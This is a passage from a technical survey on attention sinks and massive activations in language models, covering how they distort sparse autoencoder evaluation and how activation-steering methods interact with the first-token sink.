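Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Delisle and Tan (2026) applied it to middle-layer states from ten models run on Wikipedia text in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. The first component's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma 2 9B to 99.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. Plotting such data along the first component mostly separates sinks from other tokens.

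Dropping the first position (index 0) fixed the problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where that component's share fell from 97% to 3%. It barely helped in Qwen2.5 7B, where the share stayed at 99.7%, presumably because other tokens also have massive activations.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, prove why one long vector has this effect. Stack the states of a prompt as the rows of a matrix X, and let σ_1, σ_2 and so on be its singular values, which measure its strength along successive perpendicular directions. The share of direction j is p_j = σ_j² / Σ_k σ_k², and the entropy of the matrix is

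H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

Low entropy means that a few directions hold nearly everything. Now let M be the squared norm of the first state and R the sum of the other squared norms. Let α be the fraction of R that lies along the first state's direction. Projecting all rows onto that direction captures all of M and a fraction α of R. The strongest direction must capture at least as much, so

p_1 ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

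For the ten-token prompt above, p_1 is at least 96% even if the other nine states are perpendicular to the first. The companion bound then limits the entropy to at most 0.39 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for ten equally strong directions.

Earlier work had found that the entropy of language models' states drops in the middle layers and recovers near the end, a pattern known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured this entropy in six models on school mathematics problems and found that it dropped at the layers where the BOS norm rose sharply. When they removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to BOS in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and no sink formed.

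They also suggest that compression helps to explain why linear classifiers and text embeddings work best at 25% to 75% of a model's depth, where scores are 10% to 20% higher than in early or late layers. This claim is much less secure, because the proof requires only that one row be very long and doesn't limit how varied the other rows are. A classifier that reads ordinary tokens may work well in those layers for reasons unrelated to the BOS norm. The ablation can't show whether compression contributes either, because removing the sink also changes what every later token receives.

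A simpler test is to leave the model unchanged and drop the BOS row before computing the entropy. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison in an erratum. An earlier version had included the BOS token of one protein model and the end-of-sequence token of another. Removing them raised the effective dimension of the states throughout, but it still expanded and contracted with depth, so the boundary tokens had changed the size of the effect in those models without causing it. Language models may behave differently, since their BOS states can be far more extreme.

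### Why a well-reconstructed first token can do more damage

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates a state x by a sum of a few learned features:

x̂ = b + Σ_j z_j d_j

Here b is a constant vector, d_j is the direction of feature j, and z_j is its strength, which is zero for most features. Researchers judge an SAE partly by its reconstruction error. They also splice it into the model, replacing the original states with the reconstructions during a run, and measure how much the prediction loss rises.

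Reconstruction error and the loss after splicing in reconstructions can give conflicting results at the first position. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on models of the GPT-4 family. In GPT-2 small, first positions had exceptionally low normalized error (error relative to the size of the state), yet splicing in the reconstructions increased the loss there much more than at other positions. Their explanation is that the large component of the first state serves the attention of later tokens and matters little for the prediction at the first position. The mismatch disappeared in the earliest layers and the last one, where the first token's norm is ordinary.

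In Llama-3.2-3B, even a small relative error at BOS can be harmful. If the SAE's squared error there is 1% of the squared norm, the error vector is 10% as long as the state, or about 59, which is longer than an ordinary state. When the last layers cancel the massive activations, they remove only the expected values, so the error remains. The model then makes its prediction at BOS from a vector in which the error may be larger than the useful content.

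The error can also affect later tokens, because heads rely on the sink's value vector being close to zero. Suppose a head puts 97% of its attention on the sink and 3% on ordinary tokens, and the error after normalization still has 10% of the length of the sink's state. If the value matrix treats the error like ordinary content, the sink now adds almost 10% of a normal value vector to the head's output, about three times as much as all the ordinary tokens combined. A head that should add almost nothing then adds a constant vector in an arbitrary direction at every token that uses it.

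Gao and colleagues scaled every state to length one before training, which limits how much the first position influences the SAE. In the 64-token texts they used, a BOS state with the Llama norms would hold 76% of the total squared length without scaling and 1/64 with it. The SAEs still learned a feature for the first position, which was consistently the third most frequently active feature. Its value at the first token was usually between 14.6 and 14.8. It was also active at about 30% of all tokens, mostly with much smaller values that made no sense on inspection. Gao and colleagues suspect interference, meaning that other states happen to overlap slightly with the first-position direction. Someone who looked only at how often features fire could easily mistake this one for an important concept.

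### How a dominant direction hides errors

Without such scaling, an SAE can score almost perfectly while missing much of the text's content. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the variance of the states. Delisle and Tan split it into the part along the first principal component, which holds a share w_1 of the variance, and the part outside it, which they call content:

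FVU_total = w_1 · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w_1) · FVU_content

SAEs reconstruct the first component nearly perfectly, so the first term is negligible and the content error is about 1/(1 − w_1) times the reported error. This factor is 32 for Llama 3.1 8B, where w_1 is 0.969, and about 890 for Qwen2.5 7B. An SAE for the Qwen model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained.

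The dominant direction also takes up many of the SAE's features. Delisle and Tan mainly studied TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active at each token, here 64, and do not penalize how strongly they activate. A single feature pointing along the first component could reconstruct it, but several features that point partly along it work equally well if their parts in other directions cancel out, and the training objective does not favor the single feature. In the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B, about 63 of the 64 features active at tokens with massive activations were partly aligned with the first component.

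These sets of features differ from one training run to the next. The most important features are those that raise the model's loss most when set to zero. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second run with a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Much of the rise in loss from zeroing the most important features came from upsetting the cancellation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top feature and kept its contribution to the first component, they still saw 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss in the four models they tested. A large ablation effect therefore doesn't show that a feature represents anything the model uses.

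In Llama, the problem is milder, and the unstable features fire almost only at BOS. It is nearly absent in Gemma 2, where 87% to 92% of the top 50 features recur. Correcting for the first component changed the accuracy of text classifiers built on SAE features by less than one percentage point on average in every model. It mattered more for choosing which features to intervene on. The researchers picked five features from the top 50 and changed them to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". With the usual ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen2.5 7B. Leaving out features aligned with the first component raised the success rate to 9%, 32% and 4% respectively.

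### What released SAEs do with BOS

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from training and left special tokens out of the average scores. For the SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model, they also skipped the whole template prefix before the user's message, because its tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

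This rule suits Gemma 2. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in the 2B and 9B models only when BOS was present, so excluding that token from the training set should remove most of the problem. The test used a single short input, but its result agrees with the BOS experiments of Oh and colleagues. The model still needs BOS in its input while the script collects the other tokens' states. Perplexity worsened in all the Gemma models without BOS, so the SAE would otherwise train on states from a model that is working less well.

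Later suites vary more. Delisle and Tan compared content error with total error in several public releases, where a ratio near 1 means that the headline score is honest:

| SAE suite | Median ratio of content error to total error |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |
| Pythia SAEs | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |

The good result for OpenAI's SAEs depends on scaling each state to length one. On the original, unscaled GPT-2 states, the same dictionary of features has a ratio of 10.9. The Qwen Scope figure is unfair to its makers, because they removed states with extreme norms before training but did not publish their cut-off. Delisle and Tan tried removing states above 5, 10 or 20 times the median norm. Each cut-off excluded only about 0.8% of tokens in the early and middle layers they tested, and the ratio fell to about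 1.03, so these tokens had caused nearly the entire gap.

Transcoders and crosscoders have the same problem if their training data include sinks. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, and a crosscoder learns one set of features for two sets of states. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on Pythia-1.4B and found that only 3% to 4% of the top 50 features recurred across runs. After they removed the first component from both inputs, 83% to 93% recurred.

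### Training, splicing and reporting

If a model's only sink is a fixed BOS token, excluding that token from training loses nothing. In a model without BOS, excluding the first token loses the identity of the first word, which usually matters little. Models with several sinks need a rule that excludes tokens by their norm rather than at index 0. BOS in Llama-3.2-3B has 14 times the ordinary norm, so a cut-off of 10 times the median would exclude it, but a cut-off of 20 times would not.

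An SAE that never saw a sink during training can't be expected to reconstruct one. When splicing, the sinks should therefore pass through unchanged:

spliced state at t = x_t if t is a sink, and x̂_t otherwise

If the SAE has replaced the BOS state, all later tokens attend to the replacement, so the damage appears in their losses even when BOS is left out of the average.

Delisle and Tan propose an alternative that needs no list of sinks: subtract the first principal component from every state, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back when splicing in the SAE's reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content error fell in every model, by 34% in Qwen2.5 7B and by 1–5% in the others. In GPT-2, about 84% of that improvement came from ordinary tokens, which suggests that fitting the sinks had left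 the SAE less capacity for the rest of the text.

The method gives the SAE one extra number per token for the removed component. When the researchers reduced the feature budget from 64 to 63 to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its gain and three other models kept 68% to 80%. For an already trained SAE, excluding features aligned with the first component from the importance ranking makes the top 50 about as reproducible, but does not improve reconstruction.

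Whitening, which rescales the data so that all directions have similar variance, is riskier for splicing. In Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced content error by 39%, slightly more than removing the first component did under the same budget. But it raised total error to 2.4 times its original value, and later layers depend on the dominant component for their sinks.

Reporting reconstruction error and splicing loss together at each position shows patterns that an average hides. At the first position in GPT-2, reconstruction error is low but splicing loss is high, which is a good sign of a sink. Low reconstruction error near the start of a text does not indicate a sink by itself. In Gemma Scope, which excludes BOS, reconstruction error rises from almost zero over the first few tokens, probably because those tokens have little context to represent. Splicing loss also seems slightly lower at those positions,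 although the measurements are noisy.

It also helps to report the splicing loss twice, once with the sinks passed through and once with the SAE's reconstructions replacing them. The difference shows how much loss comes from reconstructing the sinks badly. Some papers report the share of loss recovered compared with setting all states to zero, but this baseline is so poor that almost any SAE looks good. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure, but the spliced model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

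## Choosing the positions for a steering vector

Building a steering vector requires choosing which tokens to extract it from and which tokens to add it to. The first position can cause trouble in either step. A vector extracted at a sink can carry massive activations into ordinary tokens, and adding a vector at a sink can change the nearly constant state that later layers rely on.

### Extracting the vector

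Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method pads the shorter prompt on the right so that the tokens line up, runs the model on both, and subtracts the states position by position. When the model later reads the user's prompt, the method adds

c (h⁺_t − h⁻_t)

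to the state at position t, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the states from the two prompts and c is the strength. GPT-2's tokenizer puts the same end-of-text marker in front of both prompts, so the two states at position 0 are identical. Their difference is exactly zero, and the edit never touches the sink. Because of the causal mask, the difference is also zero throughout any opening that the prompts share, such as a common system message.

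At the next few positions, the vector added for "Anger" minus "Calm" at strength 10 is nearly ten times as long as the state it modifies. Turner and colleagues estimate that the vector then makes up about 90% of the next block's input, yet the model still writes coherent text. A weaker vector for weddings lowered perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and by only 0.6% on others. These results show that GPT-2 tolerates large edits to ordinary tokens near the start of a prompt, but they provide no evidence about edits to its sink, because none were made there.

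Without the second prompt, the entry at position 0 no longer cancels. If the vector consists only of the states for "Love", that entry is the full state of the end-of-text marker. Adding c times that state to itself gives (1 + c)h, which points in the same direction as h, so the next block receives the same input after normalization. Adding the entry at a later position is more dangerous. With the norms from Llama-3.2-3B, a sink state of length 593 would be added to an ordinary state of length 42. If the two are perpendicular, the ordinary state turns by 86 degrees and becomes almost a copy of the sink state. Padding the shorter prompt on the left can cause a similar error, because the two prompts' BOS tokens no longer line up.

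In a model without BOS, the steering vector is also no longer exactly zero at position 0, because "Love" and "Hate" occupy that position themselves. In Qwen, both would normally develop massive activations there that point in nearly the same direction. These activations are so large that even a tiny difference in direction matters. Two states of norm 593 with a cosine similarity of 0.999 differ by a vector of length 26.5, which is 63% of the norm of an ordinary state.

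Choosing the neutral prompt to subtract requires the same care. Turner and colleagues found that repeated spaces worked best and that the end-of-text marker worked notably poorly, but they don't explain why. In Llama 3 and Mistral, where BOS can form a sink even in the middle of a text, using BOS as filler would put a sink's state into the vector.

Extracting the vector only at the last prompt token avoids most of these problems. That token can attend to the whole prompt, so its state can reflect the concept. It is rarely a sink, and measuring its norm will show when it is. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) uses the last-token states from 256 pairs of positive and negative examples, subtracting the mean of one set from the mean of the other.

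### Adding the vector only after the prompt

Contrastive Activation Addition creates a steering vector by averaging the differences in activations over many pairs of examples, such as factual and hallucinated answers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adds this vector at every position after the user's prompt. BOS is part of the prompt, so it stays unchanged in every layer. In Llama 2 Chat, the method changed behavior substantially and reduced capabilities only minimally. Steering can therefore work without changing the first position, at least for the behaviors in that study.

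The rule does not protect sinks that form in the generated text. Without BOS, Mistral-7B has its sink at the first full stop, so if the prompt contains no full stop, the sink will form in the model's answer. The rule also does not protect the secondary sinks that form thousands of tokens into DeepSeek-14B's reasoning.

A reader cannot tell from the abbreviation CAA which tokens a study steers. Aparin and Gaintseva use it for a fixed addition at every token position during generation, and do not say whether position 0 is exempt. Code meant to steer only the answer can also edit BOS. With a key-value cache, the first step of generation processes the whole prompt at once, and each later step processes one new token. A function that edits everything passing through a layer will therefore edit BOS in the first step.

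### How far an edit turns the first token's state

Blocks read normalized states, so the effect of an edit depends mainly on the angle by which it turns a state. A vector of length a that is perpendicular to a state of norm r turns it by

arctan(a / r)

In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, a vector of length 20 turns an ordinary state by about 25 degrees and the first token's state by about 2. Plain addition thus largely spares the sink, even when a script makes no exception for it. Methods that adapt the edit to each token's norm remove this protection:

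| Edit | Turn at an ordinary token (norm 42) | Turn at the first token (norm 593) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a vector of length 20 | 25° | 2° |
| Add a vector of length 20, then restore the old norm | 25° | 2° |
| Add a vector half as long as the state | 27° | 27° |
| Rotate to a cosine of 0.5 with the concept | 30° | 30° |

All rows assume the state starts perpendicular to the steering direction. Restoring the norm after adding the vector changes only the state's length, so it does not rotate the sink's state any further.

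Spherical steering is a rotation of the kind in the last row. Let s be the concept's direction, with length 1, and let v be the direction of the part of the state that is perpendicular to s. The method replaces a state of norm r by

y = r (γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

where γ is the desired cosine with the concept. At γ = 0.5, the first token's state receives a concept component of length 297, about seven times an entire ordinary state.

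Addition has the same effect if its strength varies so that every token reaches the same cosine. Aparin and Gaintseva derive the required strength for a token whose starting cosine is c:

α = r (γ √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Since α is proportional to r, reaching γ = 0.5 from a perpendicular start takes a vector of length 24 at an ordinary token and 342 at the first token.

The angle matters because a changed sink state can add unwanted content to a head's output, as SAE errors do in the previous section. The same head puts 97% of its attention on the sink. Under the same assumption about its value matrix, turning the sink state by 2 degrees makes the sink contribute about 3% of a normal value vector, roughly as much as all the ordinary tokens together. A turn of 27 degrees raises that contribution to 43%, or 14 times as much.

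The sink loses much less attention. In the earlier example with a logit of 5, a turn of 27 degrees lowers the logit to about 4.5 if the steering vector itself attracts no attention, so the sink's weight falls only from 97% to 95%. A normal sink score after steering therefore doesn't prove that the sink still works, because the change in its value vector may be far more harmful than the lost attention.

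Clamping can also change the sink's state more than plain addition does. *A Coin Flip Per Token* describes a safeguard that limits a steered state's component along the steering direction to a fixed range, whose upper limit was 40 in the experiments. An ordinary state of norm 42 rarely exceeds that limit. A state of norm 593 exceeds it when its cosine with the steering direction is only 0.07, so the safeguard could remove a large component unrelated to steering from the sink's state.

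### Steering before the massive activations appear

The first token's large norm limits how far a steering vector can turn its state, but only after the layer that creates the massive activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the norm is 20 after layer 0 and 594 after layer 5. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 20 would turn the state by 45 degrees after layer 0 and by 2 degrees after layer 5. A sensible vector for such an early layer would be shorter, but it would still turn the first token's state far more there than in a middle layer.

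The square law for massive activations suggests that the feed-forward block would largely mask a moderate edit to the first state. If an edit turns that state 25 degrees away from the trigger direction, the component along that direction falls to 90% of its old value, and the massive activations fall to about 82%. They would still dominate the state in the same proportions, so the normalized vector would hardly change. A much larger turn could push the trigger below the level at which the law applies, and the sink might then fail to form. Early steering may therefore seem harmless over a range of strengths and then suddenly break the model.

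The same vector could also create sinks at ordinary tokens if it has a large component along the trigger direction. This risk is credible because, in the speech-recognition experiment described earlier, rotating an ordinary token toward BOS gave it both a sink and massive activations. Mao and colleagues traced the trigger in Llama-3.2-1B to channel 894, so anyone who steers that model in an early layer can check the vector's entry in that channel.

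Whether a layer counts as early depends on the model. Adding a vector after the fourth layer means adding it after the massive activations appear in Llama 2 7B but before they appear in Qwen3 8B. When Turner and colleagues tried their wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2, it already worked at the first layer and worked best at the sixth. This test can't show damage to the sink, because the vector was zero at position 0.

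### The cost of preserving each token's norm

Rotation methods usually keep each state's norm fixed, on the assumption that the state's direction encodes its meaning and that an unchanged norm keeps the text fluent. Aparin and Gaintseva tested both assumptions in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering at 75% of each model's depth. In Qwen2.5 7B this is layer 21 of 28, well after the massive activations appear and before the last two layers cancel them.

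They first measured how much norms vary, using the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9% | 150% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6% | 365% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8% | 221% | 14% |
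| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

The large values in the middle column come mainly from the start of the prompt. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token can have a disproportionately large norm, and the norms settle down after a few tokens. A single outlier is enough to produce such numbers. If one of N tokens has k times the norm of the others, the variation is

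(k − 1) √(N − 1) / (N + k − 1)

For 100 tokens and k = 14, as in Llama-3.2-3B, this gives 114% even though the other 99 norms are identical. A strength based on the average prompt norm is therefore distorted in the way the previous section describes.

The probe results supported the first assumption. Across the seven models and four data sets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, scaling every state to length 1 changed a probe's accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes that received only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

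The second assumption did less well. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated states to a chosen cosine γ and then either kept the norm or multiplied it by 1.2. The table gives perplexity relative to the unsteered model and the change in the target behavior, in percentage points:

| γ | Perplexity, norm kept | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 | Behavior, norm kept | Behavior, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10× | 1.12× | +1.6 | +0.8 |
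| 0.3 | 1.71× | 1.69× | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98× | 6.21× | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8× | 83.5× | +3.5 | +4.8 |

The angle damages the model much more than the fixed norm does. At γ = 0.7, strict norm preservation nearly doubles the perplexity, but the model is unusable with or without it. At γ = 0.3, where steering already achieves most of its effect, strict preservation makes little difference.

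Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong concept crowds out other information when the norm can't grow. Disrupting the sink may also have caused some of the damage, if their edits included position 0 when they measured perplexity. Two of their comparisons help distinguish these explanations.

Aparin and Gaintseva compare two steering methods that preserve the norm of each token's state. One adds the steering vector and then restores the norm, and the other rotates every token's state by the same angle. At high strengths, the rotation raises perplexity far more. Damage to the attention sink would produce this pattern, because the addition barely turns the first token's state while the rotation turns it as much as any other. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the gap to how each method distributes its angles over tokens in general, which fits the result equally well.

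The other compares spherical steering with addition matched to the same cosine at every token. Both methods rotate the first token's state by the same angle, so the next block receives the same normalized sink vector. Later blocks add little to a state with such a large norm, so the two versions should stay nearly identical until the final layers cancel the massive activations. But spherical steering gives much higher perplexity than addition at large angles. The sink can't explain much of that gap, which must come mainly from ordinary tokens. The sink could still contribute to the damage that both methods cause.

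### Strength limits at different positions

The positions of an edit strongly affect how much steering a model can take. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, raised the strength of a vector until most outputs became corrupted or incoherent. They used the difference between the mean states of positive and negative examples, taken at the last prompt token, and multiplied it by these factors:

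| Steered positions | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Breakdown begins at these strengths, so usable strengths are lower. Llama's limit was 16 times higher when the vector was applied only at the last prompt token than when it was applied at all prompt tokens. The number of edited tokens can't fully explain this difference, because steering every output token (up to 32) had the same limit as steering one prompt token.

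Steering the attention sink at the first token is a doubtful explanation for the low limits, even though they apply to exactly the two settings that include the start of the prompt. Gao and colleagues used plain addition, which turns a long state very little. The largest massive activation in Llama 2 7B is 2,622, and turning a state that long by even 5 degrees takes a perpendicular vector of length 229. Ordinary prompt tokens would change much more. They contain the question that the model has to answer, and every output token can read their altered keys and values. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the first position, because no setting steers all prompt tokens except the first.

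Steering only some of the tokens can preserve most of the effect. *A Coin Flip Per Token* tests a method that decides independently at each position whether to add the vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxic language that steering every token achieved. For eliciting fear or sadness, about 70% of tokens had to be steered to keep three quarters of the effect. Skipping one or two sinks should therefore weaken the intended effect very little, unless those positions contribute far more than others.

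The random mask could also be used to test the effect of steering the first position. If the mask covers BOS and steers half of all tokens, BOS receives the vector in about half of the runs. Comparing fluency between runs with and without a steered BOS would show the effect, since the choices at other positions balance out on average. The study does not report this comparison. In Llama the effect would probably be small, because the strengths there were only 2 to 2.5, and a vector of length 2 would turn a state of norm 593 by 0.2 degrees.

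A second method in the same study steers a block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start, or nothing at all, depending on a single coin flip. On Gemma 2 2B, early tokens seemed to matter somewhat more than others when the two methods steered similar shares of the text:

| Method | Share of tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 28.7% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 32 tokens | 27.4% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
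| First 64 tokens | 26.1% | 0.108 | 0.092 |

The result for toxicity with 64 tokens is the opposite, so this is weak evidence. It is also unclear whether the block includes BOS. The method's description puts the block at the start of the prompt, but the shares in the table refer to generated tokens. They match a block at the start of the answer, since 32 tokens are about 30% of a 105-token text.

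### Steering only a few prompt tokens

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to Contrastive Activation Addition. It adds a vector to a few prompt tokens while the model processes the prompt, and adds nothing to the generated tokens. This changes the cached keys and values, and the generated tokens pick up the concept by attending to them. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model toward a given concept, this worked better than steering every token when both kinds of vector were trained the same way. In Qwen2.5-32B, the effect could persist over about 1,000 tokens of context.

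Some of the edited tokens may be sinks. Bao (2026) explains in the blog post *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* that the setting "p4" steers the first four tokens of the prompt. Gemma 2's chat template begins with BOS, followed by markers for the user's turn. If the count starts at BOS, all four tokens are part of the template, so their states before the edit are the same for every prompt.

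In the post, Bao compared the steering vector with a related method whose edit depends on the state it modifies, and the two learned directions had a cosine similarity above 0.96. A constant input would explain this similarity, because an edit that depends on its input becomes a fixed vector when the input never changes. The states at the opening tokens are exactly constant because the causal mask prevents those tokens from attending to the user's request. Template tokens at the end of the prompt can attend to the request, so their states can change with it.

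The training method raises a further question about BOS. Bao and colleagues learn the direction v and the strength α together, and they choose the starting values so that the edit stays in proportion to the model's width n. The entries of v start with variance λ/n and the strength starts at β√n, where λ and β are constants that they tune. The added vector then has an initial length of about

β √(λ n)

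which is 45 for a width of 2,048 and constants of 1. Their theory assumes that a state's entries neither grow nor shrink as the model gets wider. That is reasonable for ordinary tokens but not for a sink, whose largest entries can be in the thousands.

RMSNorm also weakens the gradient that reaches a token with a large norm. If BOS is one of the four tokens and already has massive activations at the steered layer, little gradient would pass through it, and the other three tokens would probably determine most of what the vector learns. Training a vector on the second to fifth tokens would test whether BOS contributes anything. Good results with "p4" suggest that a trained vector can still work when the first position is included, but they don't show that the first position causes the steering effect.

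None of the results above isolates the effect of steering the first position. Applying the same edit with and without the sink positions, as described earlier, would isolate it. Removing BOS from the prompt would not, because that changes the model's behavior even before steering. If the geometric argument is right, leaving BOS unsteered should make little difference to plain addition in the middle layers but a large difference to rotation at high γ.

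## How steering other tokens changes attention to the sink

Steering that skips position 0 leaves the sink's keys and values unchanged, but it can still raise or lower the attention the sink receives. A later token's attention to the sink depends on how strongly its query matches the sink's key compared with the keys of other tokens, and steering changes that query.

### How a steering vector shifts the logits

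The effect is easiest to calculate for query steering, which adds a vector to a head's queries and leaves the keys and the residual stream alone. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, proposed steering queries and values in this way. If r is the steering vector, λ its strength and d the number of entries in a key, the logit of token t for position j changes from s_tj to

s_tj + λ r · k_j / √d

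Softmax ignores any amount that is the same for every position, because it multiplies all the exponentials by one factor. Luo and colleagues conclude that only differences between keys matter. The gap between the logits of the sink and of another token j changes by

Δ = λ r · (k_0 − k_j) / √d

and the ratio of their attention weights is multiplied by e^Δ. The query has dropped out of the formula, so every steered token undergoes the same shift in favor of the sink or against it. In a head with 128 dimensions, a dot product of −34 gives a Δ of −3, which divides the ratio by 20.

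The difference between two ordinary tokens' keys varies from text to text, so a fixed vector has no consistent effect on their relative attention weights. The sink's key hardly varies, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that sink heads keep it well separated from the other keys. The difference k_0 − k_j therefore has a large component that hardly depends on the prompt, and a vector aligned with that component shifts the sink's weight in the same direction across prompts. Their training experiments suggest that this separation needs a large enough head dimension, since raising it from 8 to 128 increased the share of heads with a sink from 4% to 46%.

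Adding r can reduce attention to the sink even when r is perpendicular to the sink's key, k_0. In Llama 3 8B, k_0 is so short that k_0 − k_j is mostly −k_j, so r will reduce attention to the sink if it points in the direction the ordinary keys share.

The formula leaves out rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. If the code adds r before that rotation, Δ also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

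### What a lower sink logit does to a head

Take the head from the first section, with logits of 5, 1, 0 and 0, and let steering change only the first:

| Sink's logit | Sink's weight | Weight on all other tokens | Others' total relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.4× |
| 5 (unsteered) | 96.9% | 3.1% | 1× |
| 4 | 92.0% | 8.0% | 2.6× |
| 3 | 81.0% | 19.0% | 6.2× |
| 2 | 61.0% | 39.0% | 12.6× |

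At a logit of 2, the sink still has more weight than all the other tokens together, so an attention map would still show it clearly. But its value vector is close to zero, so the head's output comes almost entirely from the other tokens and grows about thirteenfold. The head now adds a substantial vector to the residual stream at tokens where it normally adds almost nothing.

In this example, the sink's weight falls by only slightly more than a third, so the change is much easier to see in the total weight on the other tokens.

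A shift in the other direction can suppress a useful head. If a head puts 20% of its attention on the sink and 80% on the text, raising the sink's logit by 3 leaves 17% for the text.

### Where the attention goes, and where it comes from

Reducing attention to the sink is not always harmful. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. For each head, they trained a query vector and a key vector to maximize attention to that document while the model wrote its answer. The extra attention came mainly from the sink. Attention to the 19 irrelevant documents did not fall, and sometimes rose slightly. Adding the vectors to the 20 heads that attended most to relevant documents raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was always lower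 when the vectors were added to more than 20 heads, as one would expect if many of the remaining heads had no useful information to retrieve.

The key vector may have had no effect. Torop and colleagues prove that adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a token's attention logits equally, so the shift cancels in the softmax. The vector could matter only if the code added it before applying the rotary position embedding.

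The same experiments suggest how a steering vector could acquire a sink component by accident. The five heads that attended most to the relevant document attended more to the sink when the prompt contained only that document. In one of these heads, the sink received 46% of the attention with one document and 29% with 20. If the positive examples for a steering vector are systematically shorter than the negative ones, the mean difference between their queries may partly encode how much to attend to the sink.

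In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) measured more precisely where redirected attention comes from, using models that take audio input. Each recording contained six speakers, and the edit was meant to make the model describe a chosen one. In 100 heads, the edit added a constant B to the attention logits of the chosen speaker's segment and subtracted B from those of the other five segments, leaving the logits of BOS and the text prompt unchanged. With B = 5, Ultravox, which uses a frozen Llama 3.1 8B as its language model, described the chosen speaker in 98.7% of trials.

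At that strength, 41% of the attention that the chosen segment gained came from the sink, 42% from the text prompt and only 17% from the other speakers. At B = 2, 82% had come from the other speakers. Softmax arithmetic alone can explain the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives 40% of its attention to the sink, 40% to the prompt, 3% to the chosen segment and 17% to the other five segments. With B = 2, the chosen segment rises to 21%, and about four fifths of the gain comes from the other segments. With B = 5, it rises to 85%. The other segments started with only 17%, so most of the gain has to come from the sink and the prompt, and the sink's share drops from 40% to 8%. A strong enough push toward any token will therefore reduce attention to the sink, even if the edit is unrelated to the sink.

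These measurements don't show how much the sink's loss of attention contributed to the change in behavior. Das suggests testing this by biasing the sink alone and leaving the segments untouched, but reports not having done so. It would be just as useful to apply the usual bias to the segments while adjusting the sink's logit to keep its weight the same. If the model still described the right speaker, the steering would not depend on reducing the sink's weight. The measurements also come from a single model, and the edit changes logits directly, so they illustrate how softmax responds to such changes but are weaker evidence of how much a typical steering vector changes the logits.

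### Removing the part of a vector that reroutes attention

Luo and colleagues argue that query steering damages a model mainly by moving attention away from the tokens it relies on. Their remedy, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes the part of the steering vector that causes this movement.

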